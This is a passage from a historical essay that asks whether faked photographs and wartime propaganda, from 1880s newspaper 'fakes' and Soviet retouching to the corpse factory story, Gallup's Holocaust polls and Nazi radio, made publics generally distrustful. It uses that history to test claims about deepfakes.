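Tucher writes mainly about the people who made the news. In the mid-1880s American reporters began to use "fake", a word from the theatre and the underworld, for the small inventions that made a story livelier. They were quite open about it. In 1887 a trade journal called the practice "not exactly lying" and gave the example of a professor's unsuitable romance, arguing that readers would rather hear about a charming brunette of 16 than the washed-out blonde of 23 who was actually involved. An 1894 handbook advised young reporters to be truthful in essentials and use their imagination for the rest.

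By the late 1890s this was becoming embarrassing. Reporters on the more serious papers had begun to see themselves as professionals who gathered facts, and they called other reporters "fakers". Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational *New York World* put up signs in its newsrooms to demand accuracy.

Photographers took up the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. A speaker told the Photographers' Association of America in 1902 that he believed in faking, and the audience reportedly responded with great enthusiasm. Edward Steichen, one of the most admired photographers of the day, wrote in 1903 that every photograph was "a fake from start to finish", because the photographer's choices always affected the result. These photographers saw themselves as artists, and retouching took skill that the new amateurs with Kodaks lacked.

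News photographers wanted a different reputation, and by about 1910 not faking was part of what it meant to be one. They presented themselves as adventurers who had to be at the scene, and in the trade press they condemned faking loudly and often. One journal exposed a newspaper that had removed a crowd of onlookers from a picture of the king of England inspecting a machine gun. Another told of a young woman who had accepted ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds so that a photographer could fake a picture of a suicide.

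The penalty for faking a photograph was mostly shame, because photographers had no licence to lose and faced no tribunal. An editor who wanted a dramatic picture could still buy one. Tucher points out that the critics singled out the most outrageous fakes and almost ignored the small improvements to snow or sky that nearly everyone made. The critics also had an interest in telling readers that "the better class of papers" never printed fakes.

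Habgood-Coote's essay treats these decades as the best historical test of predictions about deepfakes. If faked pictures destroy trust, American readers should have become generally sceptical of newspaper photographs. Instead, a debate among photographers produced new norms. But Tucher's evidence comes largely from magazines that photographers and journalists wrote for each other, which would cover the debate in detail but could easily leave out a change in what readers thought.

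What little they say about the public suggests growing trust. In 1899 a former president of the Photographers' Association told its members that people now regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth". He was hardly neutral, but Tucher also thinks the spread of amateur photography was changing public attitudes. If so, Americans trusted photographs more 30 years after the *World* asked who could trust one again, even though retouching was still routine.

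### A newspaper that faked on purpose

Not every newspaper followed the new norms. The *New York Evening Graphic* (1924–1932) specialised in what it called composographs, which its staff made by staging a scene with actors and pasting on the heads of the real people. It used them when its photographers couldn't get a picture, such as when jurors in a society divorce case inspected the wife's skin behind closed doors. The composographs often showed women partly undressed, and Habgood-Coote sees them as a forerunner of deepfake pornography.

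Habgood-Coote's essay says the *Graphic* presented these pictures as genuine. Some of them can't have fooled many people. In 1927 the paper printed a composograph of the film star Rudolph Valentino, who had died the year before, meeting the late tenor Enrico Caruso in heaven. The coined word "composograph" also hinted to regular readers that the pictures were composites. But someone who glanced at a courtroom scene on a news-stand had no such help, and the paper's sales do not show how many buyers thought they were looking at a real photograph.

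### Stalin's retouchers

In the Soviet Union, professionals faked photographs because the state that employed them required it. A famous photograph of Lenin addressing troops in Moscow in May 1920 showed Leon Trotsky and Lev Kamenev on the steps of the platform. After they fell from favour, Soviet publishers printed versions without them. Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police during the worst of Stalin's purges, was later removed from a picture of him walking beside Stalin along a canal. The British collector David King published many pairs of original and altered photographs in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997).

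Some Soviet citizens knew about the alterations because they had to make their own. King found Alexander Rodchenko's copy of a 1934 album about Uzbekistan that Rodchenko had designed. Rodchenko had covered the faces of purged officials with black ink. After Stalin's death, the authorities shot another secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, and sent subscribers to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* new pages on subjects such as the Bering Sea to replace the article about him.

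These people didn't need to examine the retouching, since they remembered the original or owned a copy. A schoolchild who had never seen Trotsky's face had no reason to notice that he was missing. Doubters had good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public protest doesn't show how many people believed the pictures.

### The senator and the Communist

In 1950 Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator from Maryland, led the inquiry that rejected Joseph McCarthy's claims about Communists in the State Department. He ran for re-election that autumn, and shortly before the vote his opponents distributed about half a million copies of a four-page tabloid. It contained a picture in which he seemed to be listening closely to Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. Editors at the *Washington Times-Herald* had made the picture from two photographs.

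The caption called the picture a composite, which was fair warning to readers who noticed the word and understood it. The picture would have been pointless, though, if its makers had expected every reader to do so.

Tydings lost by about 43,000 votes. Many people at the time blamed McCarthy and the picture, a doubtful explanation given that Maryland's Democratic governor lost by about 94,000 votes on the same day without being the target of a similar fake. Tydings did better than the rest of his party's ticket would suggest, though he might have done better still without the tabloid. A Senate subcommittee condemned the picture in 1951, but the winner kept his seat. The winner's campaign manager paid a $5,000 fine for breaking state election laws on reporting money. Pollsters do not seem to have asked Marylanders whether they thought Tydings and Browder had posed together.

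### Pixels and dismissals

In the 1980s, computers revived the old alarm about faked photographs. *National Geographic* used a computer in 1982 to move two pyramids closer together so that they would fit on its cover. In 1985 the *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine, put flying saucers over San Francisco on its cover and announced the end of photography "as evidence of anything". Adobe released Photoshop in 1990. Fineman, whose book accompanied an exhibition that Adobe helped to fund, points out that many of the program's tools reproduce much older darkroom techniques. Photographers could therefore already make many of the same changes, but Photoshop let more people make them.

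Courts hardly changed their rules for digital photographs. In the 1990s some American legal scholars wanted judges to exclude them unless there was incontrovertible proof of their accuracy. Carter reports that British, Canadian and American courts kept the old rule that a witness had to vouch for the picture. In 1998 a House of Lords committee recommended against special requirements for digital images, and asked instead for better-informed judges and secure records of who had handled each file. Buccafusco notes that critics of digital pictures repeated nineteenth-century lawyers' complaints about photographs, while treating film as trustworthy. By 2010, Carter had found no significant case that challenged the admission of digital photographs, so either few people were submitting fakes or their opponents rarely caught them.

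Newsrooms wrote down rules that had mostly been custom. In 1991 the National Press Photographers Association, the main American professional body, declared that altering the editorial content of a photograph to any degree broke its ethical standards. Employers also became much stricter.

- In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* fired Brian Walski, who had combined two of his pictures of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians into one. An employee of another newspaper noticed that some people in the background appeared twice.
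- In 2006 the news agency Reuters dropped Adnan Hajj for adding smoke to a picture of Beirut after an air strike, and withdrew all 920 of his photographs from sale. Bloggers had spotted the repeated pattern in the smoke.
- In 2014 the Associated Press cut its ties with Narciso Contreras, who had shared a Pulitzer Prize, because he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian fighter.

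Contreras's alteration was as minor as those everyone made in 1900, so the norm had become much stricter. Melcher System's *Dancing with the gods of deception*, an essay on a photography industry blog, describes the system as a chain of trust based on reputation, in which being caught once ends a photographer's career.

Strict penalties did not end the practice. Tucher reports that World Press Photo, the best-known competition for news photographs, disqualified 20% of its finalists in 2015, mostly for excessive editing. It then published a detailed code on what counts as manipulation, and the next year it disqualified 16%.

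### Did viewers learn anything from Photoshop?

Newspapers told the public in 1869 that photographs could be altered, and by the 1990s Americans had also seen composographs and the Tydings tabloid. Altman told the Senate that Photoshop fooled people for a while and that they then quickly came to understand that pictures might be altered, but the second claim is misleading about the timing. Photoshop may have reminded people of the possibility and made them think of it more often, but they already knew about it.

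There is some evidence that habits changed. Dictionaries began to list "Photoshop" as a verb. Tucher describes how exposing other people's fakes became a competitive game, with websites such as Snopes, software for detecting alterations and the catchphrase "this looks shopped". Bloggers caught Hajj when no editor at Reuters had. This suggests that some viewers became skilled at spotting fakes within about 15 years, which is slower than "pretty quickly" but much faster than Harari's two centuries.

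But these were enthusiasts, and they also suspected genuine pictures. In 2013 the technology site ExtremeTech announced that the World Press Photo of the year, Paul Hansen's picture of a funeral in Gaza, had been "faked with Photoshop". It later changed the headline to a question, and forensic experts found that the picture was a single photograph with adjusted tones.

Two stories about sharks show the same problem among the wider public. After a hurricane in 2011, a composite photograph of a shark swimming along a flooded highway spread online. It came back after later storms in other cities, and fact-checkers had to debunk it each time. In September 2022, during Hurricane Ian, a man in Fort Myers, Florida, filmed what looked like a small shark in a flooded back garden. Many viewers assumed the video was another hoax, but Associated Press journalists examined the original file and confirmed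 that it was real.

People who dismissed both stories were right about one and wrong about the other, as general sceptics would be, but two viral stories can't show how common that reaction was. To test Altman's claim properly, researchers would have needed to show people a mixture of real and altered photographs in about 1990 and repeat the test with similar people ten or 20 years later. Nobody seems to have done so. Later controlled tests measure how well people spot edits at a single moment, not how that ability changed after Photoshop arrived.

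People caught some fakes more reliably by comparing them with another picture than by looking closely. In June 1994 *Time* darkened a police photograph of O. J. Simpson for its cover. Readers noticed because *Newsweek* had put the unaltered version on its cover that week, and someone who saw only *Time* would have had little reason to object.

### Rules for people without editors

There is therefore much better evidence that producers adapted than that viewers did, which supports the view of Lopes and Habgood-Coote that professional norms sustain trust in recordings. But these norms bind only professionals, not whoever made the shark picture. They may not bind professionals outside the office either, since newspaper employees made the Tydings composite. Where the state ran the press, as under Stalin, professionals were expected to fake photographs on demand.

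A defender of norms can reply that norms don't need to bind everyone. If careful outlets punish faking, viewers can sort pictures by source, as traders sorted banks, and be fairly safe no matter how many fakes circulate elsewhere. Outsiders can also help enforce the rules, as the bloggers could with Hajj because Reuters had a reputation to lose.

The reply depends on viewers knowing which outlets are careful, and fakers try to keep them from knowing. Tucher (2023), in *Not Exactly Lying*, observes that fake journalists now claim to be the only ones upholding the traditional principles of journalism. Anyone can use the language that news photographers once used to set themselves apart.

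Trust in reputation can also make professionals less careful. In 2021 Jonas Bendiksen, a member of the prestigious agency Magnum, published a book of photographs from Veles, a town in North Macedonia known for producing false news. He had added the people and bears with computer graphics. A leading photojournalism festival showed the pictures, but nobody there publicly questioned them, and Bendiksen eventually had to expose the hoax himself. According to Melcher System, nobody checked because he had never deceived them before.

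## Polls, interviews and wartime archives: distrust after propaganda

In April 1917, two British newspapers falsely reported that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat. The story became the best-known example of atrocity propaganda, meaning stories of enemy cruelty, whether true, exaggerated or invented, that people spread to win support for a war. Many who had believed it resolved not to be fooled again, and some of them had to judge the first reports of the Holocaust 25 years later. By then, pollsters were asking samples of the public what they believed.

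### The corpse factory

Neander (2013), in *The German Corpse Factory*, traces the story to several rumours. The German army collected dead horses and other animals and processed them for fat, a practice that was new to the French and Belgians living nearby and made them suspicious. Belgians also heard that the Germans were burning their dead soldiers in a degrading way. People in Britain and France knew that the naval blockade had left Germany short of fat, and they heard rumours that it was using the bodies to make margarine, or glycerine for explosives. British propagandists spread a version in China and Australasia around the beginning of March 1917. Later that month the Belgian exile press described a factory in Germany, near the border, that processed the bodies of soldiers killed on the western front.

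A genuine German article then seemed to confirm all this. On 10 April the war correspondent Karl Rosner mentioned in a Berlin newspaper that he had passed an army plant that processed *Kadaver* into lubricating oil, pig feed and fertiliser. The word normally means an animal carcass, but the British translation used "corpse". On 17 April *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, both owned by Lord Northcliffe, printed the Belgian story together with the German passage. The news agency Reuters, whose general manager also held a senior post in British propaganda, sent the story around the world the same day.

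Readers who compared sources had reason to treat the apparent admission in a Berlin newspaper as strong corroboration, because a German paper had no motive to make people hate the Germans, as Belgian exiles did. Joseph Mead would probably have given it extra weight, as a letter from Catholic Brussels reporting a Protestant success deserved. The article was not forged, but only someone who knew German well could see that it did not mention human bodies.

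Historians disagree about who was most responsible for such stories. Adrian Gregory argues that most of them began as rumours that newspapers then printed, so the public often misled the press. Neander accepts much of this but thinks the press and the public reinforced each other. A rumour looked respectable once *The Times* had printed it. Readers then repeated it and wrote letters about it, and editors decided whether to print more. The rumours were older than the articles, but someone still chose the translation, so Neander's own evidence supports his view.

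In October 1925 Brigadier-General John Charteris, who had been head of intelligence at British headquarters in France, told an audience in New York that he had invented the story by tampering with photographs taken from dead Germans. When he got home, he denied having said so. His claim is hard to reconcile with the rumours that were already circulating, so it may itself have been false. But it caused an uproar, and on 2 December 1925 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that he accepted the German government's assurance that the story had no foundation. Neander calls this a formal apology, though Chamberlain only accepted a denial.

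The Labour MP Arthur Ponsonby, who had opposed the war, collected many more such stories in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928). Most were false reports, but a few involved forgery. In 1914 a Scottish teenager named Kate Hume forged letters claiming that German soldiers had mutilated and killed her sister, a nurse who was alive in Yorkshire. Ponsonby also described genuine photographs published with false captions. A French magazine, for example, presented pictures of the victims of a Russian pogrom as pictures of victims of the Germans.

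Ponsonby was fooled at least once. His book traces a report about church bells through several newspapers, each adding to it, until the last claimed that the Germans had hung Belgian priests in the bells as living clappers. A German newspaper seems to have made up the sequence in 1915 to mock the Allied press. Ponsonby had become good at doubting stories that helped the Allies but was less careful with one that made them look foolish.

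### Killings that people stopped believing in

Some of the crimes were real. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), John Horne and Alan Kramer used Belgian, French and German records to show that the German army killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France between August and October 1914. At Dinant, on the river Meuse, soldiers shot 674 people, including small children. Many of the soldiers sincerely believed that civilian snipers were attacking them everywhere. Horne and Kramer find almost no evidence of such snipers and treat the belief as a collective delusion, much like the Great Fear of 1789, though in 1914 the people who held it were soldiers rather than villagers.

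During the First World War, Allied governments reported real killings of civilians by German soldiers, but they also circulated stories without good evidence, such as that the soldiers were cutting off children's hands. The British government's Bryce Report of 1915 included both kinds of story and relied heavily on unnamed refugees who had not testified under oath. When the false stories were discredited in the 1920s, many people in Britain and America concluded that German atrocities in general had been invented.

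This is a clear case of general scepticism, and people could have done better at telling the true stories from the false ones. The people of Dinant could name their dead, whereas nobody ever produced one of the children whose hands had supposedly been cut off. The historian Jeff Lipkes accuses postwar writers of using the false stories as "red herrings" to draw attention away from the real crimes. He argues that a false story is good evidence of wartime dishonesty only if it appeared in a reputable newspaper or an official statement. That is a sensible test, and the corpse factory story easily meets it, though Neander complains that Lipkes doesn't define a reputable newspaper.

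### Reports from Poland

On 2 September 1942 the Polish embassy in Washington received a cable from Recha Sternbuch, who represented an Orthodox Jewish rescue organisation in Switzerland. It said that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from Warsaw and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The death toll was too low, since the Germans had already sent far more than 100,000 people from Warsaw to the death camp at Treblinka. The claim about soap and fertiliser was a version of the corpse factory story, and serious Holocaust scholars have never accepted it.

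Officials noticed the resemblance at once. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, saw the cable two days later and wrote in his diary that it was "a good deal more likely to be true" than in the last war. On 28 September the American consul in Geneva, Paul Squire, advised Washington that some reports included stories "obviously left over from the horror tales of the last war". In November Rabbi Stephen Wise, president of the American Jewish Congress, told a press conference that the Germans had killed two million Jews and used their bodies for soap. The death toll was again too low, but anyone who recognised the soap story had reason to doubt the figure too.

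On 27 August 1943, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote a minute about a planned Allied declaration on German crimes in Poland. Reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse factory story, which he called "a grotesque lie", and he complained that it had led people to dismiss true stories as propaganda. He accepted that the Germans were trying to destroy all Jews who were unfit for manual labour, but did not think there was good evidence of gas chambers. Britain and the United States removed the reference to gas chambers from the declaration.

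Cavendish-Bentinck warned that a false story could lead people to dismiss true ones, yet he made that mistake himself. He also wrote that Poles, and Jews even more, tended to exaggerate German atrocities. His minute is therefore evidence of both prejudice and the effect of the earlier propaganda, and it is impossible to tell how much each influenced him.

By the summer of 1944 doubt was much harder to excuse. That July Soviet troops captured the Majdanek camp near Lublin, and Western correspondents walked through it. On 13 September *The Christian Century*, an American Protestant weekly that had opposed entering the war, still called the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked". The Pittsburgh Press had judged the evidence better. Its 21 July editorial, *Extermination camps* (1944), said there had been "little doubt" for many months that the Nazis were running such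 camps.

Caution was reasonable when the first reports of the murders arrived, but it should not have lasted. Suppose an official in 1942 gave the reports a 10% chance of being true and, because of the corpse factory story, thought each new one was only three times as likely if the murders were happening as if they weren't. One report should have raised the estimate to 25%, a second independent report to 50% and a fourth to 90%. Two years later the evidence included Polish couriers, escaped prisoners and journalists who had seen a camp. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote that nobody wanted to be misled twice in one generation, which explains why people set a high standard of proof but not why some of them barely changed their minds as the proof arrived.

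### What Americans told Gallup

These documents record the views of officials and editors. The best evidence for the wider public's views is a series of polls by George Gallup's institute. In a survey of 13 to 18 September 1939, two weeks after the war began, the institute asked, "Do you have confidence in the news from Germany at the present time?", and then the same about England and France.

| Interviews | Subject of the question | Result |
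|---|---|---|
| 13–18 September 1939 | Confidence in news from Germany | Complete 1%, some 33%, none 66% |
| 13–18 September 1939 | Confidence in news from England and France | Complete 8%, some 62%, none 30% |
| January 1943 | Whether the killing of two million Jews was true or just a rumour | Fewer than half said true |
| November 1944 | Whether stories that Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps were true | About three quarters said true |
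| May 1945 | Whether reports that Germans had killed many people in the camps, or let them starve, were true | 84% said true |

In 1939, Americans were more than twice as likely to have at least some confidence in news from the Allies as in news from Germany, which is consistent with a public that judged its sources separately rather than distrusting all news. *Time*'s *What the U. S. Believes*, on a similar finding in a survey by its sister magazine *Fortune*, described Americans as reluctant to believe even what their own honest press could find out, and blamed the propaganda of the previous war. But there was no such poll in 1914, so nobody knows whether confidence had fallen.

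Complete confidence in the Allied news was not the right answer either. Time reported that the censor had passed two conflicting stories about Britain's first air-raid scare before an official version came out. In such conditions, "some confidence" was probably the best-calibrated choice on Gallup's list.

The same survey covered a claim that historians can check, about who sank the British liner *Athenia* on 3 September. A German submarine had sunk it, but Germany denied this. In Gallup's later account, 60% of Americans thought the Germans had done it, 9% thought they hadn't, and 31% were unsure. Gallup's printed collection of polls combines the last two groups as 40% who said the Germans had not sunk it, which makes Americans look far more gullible than they were. Most people who gave an opinion were right, but most Americans also favoured the Allies, and partisanship would have produced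 the same answer.

Memories of propaganda also depended on what people wanted their country to do. In October 1939, 68% of Americans told Gallup that entering the First World War had been a mistake. Asked why the country had entered, 34% said America had been "the victim of propaganda and selfish interests", the most common choice. By 1941, after Germany had conquered most of western Europe, only about four in ten still thought entering had been a mistake, according to *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* (Greene and Newport, 2018). The two figures may treat people without an opinion differently, but the drop is large, and historians published nothing in those two years that could explain it.

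By November 1944 a large majority of Americans believed that the Germans were committing mass murder. Gallup (1944) reported this on 3 December under the headline *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans*, and the line below added that the public's guess about the number of victims was too small. Well over five million Jews were dead by then. Greene and Newport report that 36% of those who answered put the number at 100,000 or fewer, and just under a quarter put it at more than a million.

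Allied troops then reached camps in Germany itself. In April 1945 General Eisenhower visited one at Ohrdruf and asked for members of Congress and journalists to see the camps. He told his superior, General Marshall, that he had gone so that he could testify if anyone ever dismissed the reports as propaganda. The next month Gallup (1945) published the highest figure in the series, in *84 Per Cent Believe the German Atrocity Stories Are True*. Even then, another 9% thought the reports true but exaggerated.

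Gallup's interviewers picked their own respondents to fill quotas, and the poll samples had too few poor people and Black Southerners. The wording of the question changed each time, and the 1944 and 1945 versions asked about "people", so someone could say yes without knowing that the Germans were trying to kill every Jew in Europe. The rise in belief was probably real, but nobody can say exactly how large it was.

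### Why so many people doubted

Neander and Marlin (2010), in *Media and Propaganda*, argue that the repudiation of the corpse factory story in 1925 encouraged disbelief in early reports of the Holocaust and so contributed to the weak response when Jewish refugees needed somewhere to go. The claim about disbelief is well supported for officials and journalists, who said so at the time, but the public's disbelief had other possible causes.

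Antisemitism was common in America: in April 1938, 54% of Americans agreed that the persecution of Jews in Europe was partly the Jews' own fault, and 11% thought it was entirely their fault. PBS's *Disbelief of Atrocities* notes that antisemites and isolationists suspected European Jews of inventing horror stories to draw America into the war. Someone who already believed this would have doubted the reports even if the corpse factory story had never circulated.

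The crime was also unlike anything people knew. Jan Karski, a Polish resistance officer whom PBS gives as an example of a messenger, had secretly visited the Warsaw Ghetto. Some people told him that a practical nation would not kill skilled workers in the middle of a war. Karski later recalled that in 1943 Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, heard him out and said he was unable to believe him, but insisted he was not calling Karski a liar. Frankfurter was Jewish, so prejudice can't explain his reaction. The War Refugee Board, an agency that President Roosevelt had set up to rescue victims of the Nazis, expected the same disbelief when it published eyewitness accounts of Auschwitz in November 1944. It described the atrocities as so revolting that "the minds of civilized people find it difficult to believe" them, according to JTA's *War Refugee Board Releases Report on Extermination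 of Millions of Jews*.

To counter disbelief, the Board stressed that the accounts had been written independently and coincided, and the newspaper article *The Inside Story of Mass Murdering By Nazis* repeated this. One account came from two Slovak Jews who had escaped from Auschwitz in April 1944, and another from a Polish major who was not Jewish. Gallup was interviewing in the month the report came out, and most respondents had probably answered before its release.

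Editors made the news easy to miss. On 26 November 1944 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* ran the Associated Press story about the Board's report on page 1, under the headline "Nazi Murder of Millions Is a Fact Beyond Denial". The *Pittsburgh Sun-Telegraph* put an agency story of the same day, "Nazi Mass Murder in Poland Told", on page 8. Two newspapers are weak evidence, but in *Buried by The Times* (2005) Laurel Leff counted 1,186 stories about the fate of Europe's Jews in the *New York Times* during the war, only 26 of them on the front page. Readers commonly take a story's position as a sign of how far the editors believe it, so a reader who found two million deaths reported on an inside page might have doubted the story because it wasn't on page 1.

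These causes are hard to measure separately because they affected one another. Editors also remembered the corpse factory, and may have put the stories on inside pages for that reason. The low guesses of 1944 could come from suspicion, since people who expect exaggeration will cut the numbers down, but they could equally come from ignorance or an inability to imagine such a crime.

One poll suggests that the earlier propaganda had a limited effect. In November 1938, two weeks after the Nazis attacked Jews across Germany on Kristallnacht, 94% of Americans told Gallup that they disapproved of the Nazi treatment of Jews. Hardly any of them can have thought the reports were invented. American correspondents had seen the broken shops themselves, whereas nobody could send a reporter to Treblinka. The propaganda of 1917 seems to have made people doubt mainly reports that journalists could not check.

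Belief didn't lead people to help either. In the week when 94% disapproved, 72% opposed letting more Jewish exiles from Germany into the country, so Neander and Marlin's argument about refugees is weak for the prewar years. Opinion later became more generous. The Washington Examiner's *Why Did Gallup Omit Its Own Holocaust Poll?* criticises Greene and Newport for omitting an April 1944 poll in which 70% supported temporary refuge for people the Nazis had persecuted. The article attributes the shift to the end of the Depression and the turn in the war, which had made refugees seem less of a threat.

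### An institute against propaganda

Some Americans tried to teach the public to judge better. In 1937 the Boston businessman Edward Filene and Clyde Miller, who taught education at Columbia University, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. Filene wanted schools to teach people how to think, so that pressure groups could not sway them so easily. The Institute published a monthly newsletter and supplied material to teachers. It became famous for a list of seven devices that propagandists used:

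- name calling
- glittering generalities, or linking a cause to fine words such as "democracy"
- transfer, which borrows the prestige of something that people respect
- testimonial
- plain folks
- card stacking, or selecting only the facts that suit one side
- bandwagon

The list has a serious weakness as a guide to truth because honest people use the same devices. The War Refugee Board's report on Auschwitz was accurate, but it also aroused strong emotion, called the atrocities diabolical and invoked the president's authority. If a device is about as common in true messages as in false ones, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reader learns almost nothing from spotting it. Someone who rejected every message that contained one would distrust true and false messages about equally.

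Critics saw the problem at the time. A. J. Bauer's *Glittering Generalities* (2024), a study of the Institute's papers, quotes the sociologist William Garber, who wrote in 1942 that breaking a statement into parts doesn't necessarily lead to understanding. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations business, mocked the idea that one could pass public debate through a sieve and keep "nuggets of truth". Even the psychologist Hadley Cantril, the Institute's president in 1938, worried that it was "wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle".

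The historian Charles Beard, who sat on the board, proposed better questions about who was spreading a belief, who was paying for it and who expected to gain. These questions help readers sort sources. From 1938 the newsletter adopted more of his approach, with case studies of particular campaigns. It exposed American fascist groups, debunked the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, and in 1939 published a book on the speeches of Father Charles Coughlin, an antisemitic priest with a huge radio audience.

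Cantril reported constant criticism from "people like Gallup" that the Institute examined only reactionary propaganda. The Institute responded with an issue on Communist propaganda, which one board member, the psychologist Leonard Doob, tried to stop because he thought it would help the enemies of liberalism. In 1941 a congressional committee began to investigate the Institute. Bauer argues that the Institute's leaders had always confused their progressive politics with democracy, and so treated people who disagreed with them as victims of propaganda. Filene had told Miller in 1937 that his donations would be limited if the work turned out to be merely "scientific".

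Bauer relies on the directors' correspondence, which is excellent evidence of their motives but not of what readers learned. The Institute does not seem to have tested whether its readers became better at telling true claims from false ones or only more suspicious, as modern controlled experiments on media lessons do. The newsletter closed in early 1942, officially because dispassionate analysis was easy to misunderstand in wartime. Miller, who had wanted to continue, said that subscribers were not renewing and the money had run out.

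### Rumour clinics

In March 1942 the *Boston Herald* began a weekly column called the Rumor Clinic, with help from the Harvard psychologists Gordon Allport and Robert Knapp. Volunteers, including bartenders and others who heard a lot of talk, passed on rumours going round the city. The column printed one or more of them with a refutation based on official information. According to one, a woman who worked in a munitions factory went to have her hair waved and her head exploded. More than 40 newspapers and magazines eventually ran something similar.

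Knapp sorted 1,089 rumours that people had sent in during September 1942. About two thirds were hostile to some group, such as Jews, Black Americans, the British or the government. A quarter were fearful, and only 2% were hopeful. Most of them fitted what the tellers already felt, as did the additions to the robber's lie in Wales.

Government information officers disliked the clinics because a column that repeats a rumour also spreads it. Counterfeit detectors had the same drawback. The psychologists Floyd Allport (Gordon's brother) and Milton Lepkin tested the officers' concern in Syracuse, New York, with rumours about waste and privilege in rationing. People who had heard a rumour before were more likely to believe it. Regular readers of the local clinic were somewhat less likely to believe the rumours, but they may have been doubters already.

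In *An Analysis of Rumor* (1946), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman describe another study, which shows how easily researchers in such studies could mistake trust in the government for good judgement. On 20 February 1942 they asked 200 students whether American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than officially reported, and 68% said yes. Three days later President Roosevelt said on the radio that rumours had exaggerated the losses. Among similar students who knew of the speech, the share fell by 24 points, while among those who didn't it stayed at about two thirds.

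Allport and Postman called the students who doubted the official report "rumor-believers", but those who thought the government was hiding something were right. The first report had left out the sinking of the battleships *California* and *West Virginia*, as the Navy admitted at the end of 1942. The wilder rumours, that Japan had destroyed the whole fleet, were false. Roosevelt's speech seems to have made students less accurate about whether the government was hiding something.

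A related flaw was that the clinics dealt almost entirely with false stories, so a reader who learned to call everything a rumour would almost always have been right. No clinic appears to have mixed in true stories that sounded false, though such stories were available in the autumn of 1942.

### What Soviet refugees believed

In the Soviet Union the state controlled every newspaper and radio station, and people had far longer to adjust to propaganda. After the Second World War hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens remained in the West, many of them former prisoners or forced labourers. In 1950 and 1951 a team from Harvard University studied them, mostly in West Germany, Austria and the United States. It collected about 2,700 long questionnaires and more than 300 interviews in which refugees told their life stories. Bauer and Gleicher (1953), in *Word of mouth communication in the Soviet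 Union*, used this material to find out where people had got their news. (Raymond Bauer was a social psychologist at Harvard.)

Conversation was one of the main sources of news for every social group, and many refugees considered it more reliable than the official media. Peasants saw few newspapers and relied on talk instead, while educated people in the cities read the press closely and used talk to correct what they had read. An engineer might read in *Pravda* that a harvest had gone well, then hear from a cousin in the countryside that people there were hungry.

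The educated refugees' method resembles Mead's and was probably the best that people in their position could do. A friend who passed on forbidden news risked arrest, and so had reason not to do it idly. But trusting a friend does not protect against a mistake earlier in the chain, as people in Swansea had found when they heard that the king was dead. The interviewers learned which sources the refugees had trusted, but could not check how often those sources had been right.

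The people interviewed had refused to go home, so they probably distrusted the Soviet press more than those who went back. Some may have told the American interviewers what they thought Americans wanted to hear, and most were recalling conversations from ten or more years earlier.

Distrust of the official press could be disastrous when the press was right. Soviet newspapers reported the Nazi persecution of Jews in the 1930s, but almost stopped doing so after Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939. Historians of the German occupation describe people, including Jews, who had dismissed the earlier reports as propaganda or who remembered the orderly German troops of 1918. Some of these people decided not to flee when the Germans invaded in June 1941.

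Later surveys suggest that people kept relying on word of mouth for decades. In data the Hoover Institution published on Soviet cities, 49% of people named it as a source of local news, the same share as newspapers and more than radio (44%), official meetings (43%) or television (38%). The accompanying analysis treats this as a sign of scepticism towards the Soviet media, but also notes that centralised television covered local events poorly, and people in any country hear about their own street mostly from the neighbours.

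Television and newspapers were the main sources of national and international news, though people still used word of mouth. Those who relied on it were also much more likely to listen to Western radio, so some of what neighbours told each other probably came from foreign broadcasts, and two friends who agreed about a foreign crisis may have been repeating the same one.

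## Natural experiments: radio propaganda

Polls and interviews record what people said they trusted, but not how broadcasts affected them. A Soviet refugee who distrusted the official press might still have absorbed much of it. Economists have measured the effects of radio propaganda more directly, by comparing places that could receive a station with similar places that couldn't. This is a natural experiment because chance, rather than a researcher, determines who hears the message. The studies measure how much slanted broadcasts changed people's behavior, but not deception by forged evidence, since the speakers relied mainly on argument, abuse and false reports.

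### Reception by accident

To measure the effect of radio propaganda, researchers compare places a signal could reach with places it could not. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading, because people tend to tune in to speakers they already like. Suppose two villages lie 60 km from a transmitter and a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. The ridge has nothing to do with the villages' politics, so if they voted alike before the broadcasts and differently afterwards, the broadcasts are a likely cause.

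To do this for hundreds of places, researchers enter each transmitter's position, power and frequency into the Irregular Terrain Model, a program that predicts how hills weaken a signal. They can also calculate how strong the signal would be over smooth ground. Among places with the same smooth-ground signal, differences in reception come from the terrain.

The method assumes that reception is related to the outcome only through the broadcasts, once researchers have controlled for factors such as population and past votes. A ridge that blocks the signal could break this assumption by also keeping out trade or newspapers. Researchers cannot prove the assumption, but they can look for signs that it fails. If it holds, reception should not correlate with votes cast before the broadcasts began, places with good and poor reception should be alike in other ways, and a station with harmless content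 should have no effect.

### German radio changes sides

German radio stations avoided politics until 1929, when the government began to broadcast news and speeches that favoured its own side. The government kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. On 30 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. He had never spoken on the radio, but he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

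*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares votes in about 958 districts at five elections. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so the paper also uses distance from transmitters. It controls for distance from large towns and for earlier votes. Radio content changed sharply while reception changed little, which is the study's best safeguard. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception made no difference to any party's vote.

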